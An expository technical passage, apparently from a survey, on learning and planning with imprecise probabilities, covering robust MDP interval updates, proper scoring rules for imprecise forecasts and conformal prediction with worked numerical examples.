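*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes linearly updating intervals, whose ends are weighted averages of the old ends and the new frequency. For example, suppose the old interval is 0.85 to 0.95 and has the same weight as 50 attempts. After 50 new attempts with 35 successes, a plain weighted average gives 0.775 to 0.825. The interval has moved quickly towards the new success rate of 0.7 but does not yet contain it. The method also allows for conflict between the old interval and new data, and a small modification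 extends it to environments that change. Badings and colleagues report that the method does well in tests and adapts easily, but has no formal guarantee of correctness.

An agent could instead widen its intervals when recent data look wrong. It then has to decide how much bad luck to tolerate before concluding that the world has changed. If the gripper really succeeds 90% of the time, three failures in a row have only a 1 in 1,000 chance, but the agent can expect to see them about ten times in 10,000 attempts.

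### Other obstacles

Drift is one of six challenges that Badings and colleagues listed in 2023. Another is to combine different sorts of uncertainty in one model. An interval MDP can represent how slippery a floor is, and a multiple-environment MDP can represent whether a bridge exists, but a robot may need both. A drone's planner may need a distribution for random gusts and an interval for the drone's unknown mass. Badings and colleagues knew of one recent method that handled both in continuous systems with formal guarantees, but it required a lot of computation. They also wanted planning methods that don't assume rectangularity and aren't too slow. The faster algorithms by Ho and colleagues partially achieve this, since they let the errors of different actions in one state depend on each other.

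An agent that can gather data must also choose which action to try next. A familiar action can be better to test than an unfamiliar one if its possible results differ more in value. Suppose that each of two actions leads to one of two states. The agent has tried the first action 10 times, and its two possible results differ in value by 1. It has tried the second 100 times, and its results differ by 50. By Hoeffding's formula, one more trial narrows the half-width by 0.020 for the first action and 0.0007 for the second. Multiplying these by the differences in value gives increases in the guaranteed value of 0.02 and 0.034, so the second action is the better one to test. This calculation is harder for a whole MDP, because each value depends on later ones. Schnitzer and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the agent takes the action that would be best under the most favourable model in the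 set. Such an agent would try running the machine fast, which a purely robust agent would never do. Their guarantee holds however the agent collects its data.

Expert knowledge usually comes as a distribution over models, not a set. A designer might then ask for a policy that is safe under 99% of that distribution. The 1% to ignore is hard to choose because it should contain the models that are worst for the policy, and the planner has not chosen the policy yet. Song and colleagues' quantile method from 2026 addresses a version of this problem, but its step-by-step form can produce policies far more cautious than the designer asked for.

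Progress since 2023 is easiest to see in problems with many dimensions. In the network of twenty machines, an agent that ignores the structure has to learn separately about more than a million joint states. If each machine has two neighbours, an agent that uses the structure has to learn only 8 failure probabilities per machine, or 160 in all, and every step provides data about 20 of them. Schnitzer and colleagues measured the benefit on a task in which aircraft avoid collisions. The standard method needed a million recorded runs to reach a given guarantee. A factored version with older distance-based sets needed 300,000, and one with binomial intervals and McCormick inequalities needed 60,000. However, the designer has to know the structure beforehand. Continuous systems can also have too many states to learn about separately, since dividing each of six dimensions into 20 parts gives 64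 million cells.

Partial observability makes all of this harder because the interval methods above count transitions between states, which an agent cannot do when it does not see the states. More data may not help, as in Quaeghebeur's example of the cheap blood test. Badings and colleagues described the combination of hidden states and uncertain probabilities as significantly understudied.

### Scoring a range

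A designer can test a set of probabilities by comparing it with outcomes. If a forecaster gives rain a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 on 100 similar days and it rains on 80 of them, the range was too low. But a range from 0 to 1 is consistent with any number of rainy days, so this test can detect ranges that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide.

Single probabilities have a better test. A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if forecasters always expect the lowest penalty from reporting exactly what they believe. De Finetti's squared penalty has this property. Someone who believes in rain to degree 0.6 and forecasts f expects a penalty of

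0.6(1 − f)² + 0.4f² = 0.24 + (f − 0.6)²

which is lowest at f = 0.6.

In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no continuous rule that scores a range with a single number is strictly proper. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result: if honesty is never to be worse than another report under any probability in the forecaster's set, the rule must give every forecast the same score. The weather shows why:

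1. Someone who knows nothing holds the whole range from 0 to 1, which includes certainty of rain and certainty of no rain. For honesty to be safe under both, "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report, whatever the weather.
2. Someone who believes exactly 0.6 can then report "0 to 1" and lose nothing. For an honest "0.6" to do as well on average, it must score the same as "0 to 1" in both kinds of weather.
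3. The same reasoning applies to every other forecast, so all forecasts score the same and the rule rewards nothing.

The philosopher James Joyce holds both that accuracy makes beliefs rational and that beliefs should be imprecise. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that these views are incompatible. Their argument would not affect someone who defends ranges on other grounds, such as fidelity to the evidence. Singh and colleagues mention another response, by Jason Konek, that the lack of such a rule reflects what imprecision is.

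In their own solution, the decision-maker who will use the forecast announces beforehand that it will pick a random point in the reported range, act on that probability and pay the forecaster a share of the result. Suppose the forecaster's true range is 0.3 to 0.6, every point in the reported range is equally likely to be picked, and the payment follows the squared penalty. The forecaster judges its prospects using the point at the same relative position in its own range. If it reports 0.4 to 0.5 instead, its expected penalty rises by about 0.003, and any report other than its true range also raises the penalty. The point has to be random because, if the decision-maker always used the midpoint, the forecaster could report 0.45, or any other range centred there, and expect the same payment.

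The scheme works only if the forecaster agrees to use the decision-maker's rule to resolve its own indecision. A forecaster that used maximin, for instance, might have reasons to report something other than its honest range. The scheme also rewards honesty, but an honest forecaster can still be poorly informed. If it rains on 45% of days, the penalty for the honest range is 0.0075 per day higher than for an accurate flat forecast of 0.45, but 0.015 lower than for an inaccurate flat forecast of 0.3.

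In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues keep an ordinary proper score and ask which single forecasts the agent would find acceptable under it. Suppose the agent's set contains just two probabilities for rain, 0.3 and 0.6. Under E-admissibility, the acceptable forecasts are exactly those two, so the answer reveals the set. Under maximality, everything in between is also acceptable. Under maximin with the squared penalty, only 0.5 is acceptable, which reveals very little about the set. The method still depends on the agent to list its acceptable forecasts fully and honestly.

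Asking an agent for its buying and selling prices, as Walley's interpretation suggests, has a different weakness. Schervish and colleagues point out that an agent facing someone who may already know the outcome can protect itself by buying only at 0 and selling only at 1, which makes it look completely ignorant whatever it believes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids asking what an agent believes. It turns the output of almost any prediction method into a region that contains the next result at a guaranteed rate. Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, explains it with children's heights. Suppose nine children from a similar background measure 120, 122, 124, 125, 126, 127, 128, 130 and 132 cm, and the aim is an 80% region for a tenth:

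1. Choose a measure of strangeness, such as the difference between a child's height and the average of the others.
2. Pick a candidate height for the tenth child and add it to the list.
3. Work out the strangeness of all ten heights, and find the fraction that are at least as strange as the candidate, counting the candidate itself. This fraction is the candidate's p-value.
4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is above 0.2.
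5. Repeat for every candidate height.

A candidate of 131 cm has a p-value of 0.4 and stays in the region. A candidate of 140 cm is the most unusual of the ten, so its p-value is 0.1 and it is excluded. The remaining region is 120 to 132 cm.

The guarantee requires the heights to be exchangeable, which means that the order of measurement carries no information. The tenth child is then no more likely than any other to be among the two strangest, so its height falls outside the region at most 20% of the time. The guarantee holds for any number of children and any measure of strangeness, but a poor measure makes the regions wider than necessary. Too little data also widens them. With only nine earlier children, every p-value is at least 0.1, so a 95% region contains every possible height.

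Repeating the whole procedure for every candidate would take too long with a trained network, so split conformal prediction trains the network once, on one part of the data, and measures strangeness on another. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the guarantee holds on average over cases, but generally not for each input. Suppose a robot predicts where people will walk. Its regions could be right every time in quiet corridors, which make up 90% of cases, and half the time in crowded ones, and still be right 95% of the time overall. This matters for planning because a new policy changes which cases come up. If the robot switched to a route that was crowded half the time, its regions would be right only 75% of the time.

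The p-values also define a credal set. Chau and colleagues raise the largest p-value to 1 and treat the results as degrees of possibility, so that no event may have a probability above the highest p-value among its members. If a picture then has p-values of 1 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.04 for "fox", the set contains every distribution that gives "fox" at most 0.04 and "dog or fox" at most 0.3. The 95% conformal region is "cat or dog", which is also the smallest group of labels with a lower probability of at least 0.95. When every label has a low p-value, the picture is probably unlike the earlier data, and raising the largest p-value to 1 hides this warning.

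This gives a designer a credal set without a prior, but the guarantee still covers only average results, so the true probabilities for this picture may lie outside the set. In Chau and colleagues' experiments, measures based on the whole set often ranked uncertain pictures better than the number of labels in one region did. Whether they also beat measures based on ordinary probabilities depended on the task and on how strangeness was measured. Chau and colleagues also prove that, for common ways of predicting numerical quantities, the corresponding set is the same for every input, so it cannot show which predictions are less certain.

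Conformal prediction does not favour sets over single distributions as a starting point. Caprio defines a result's strangeness by how improbable it is under a Bayesian posterior. With enough data and under some technical conditions, the conformal region approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. A bad prior may make the regions wide, but they keep their average guarantee as long as the data are exchangeable.
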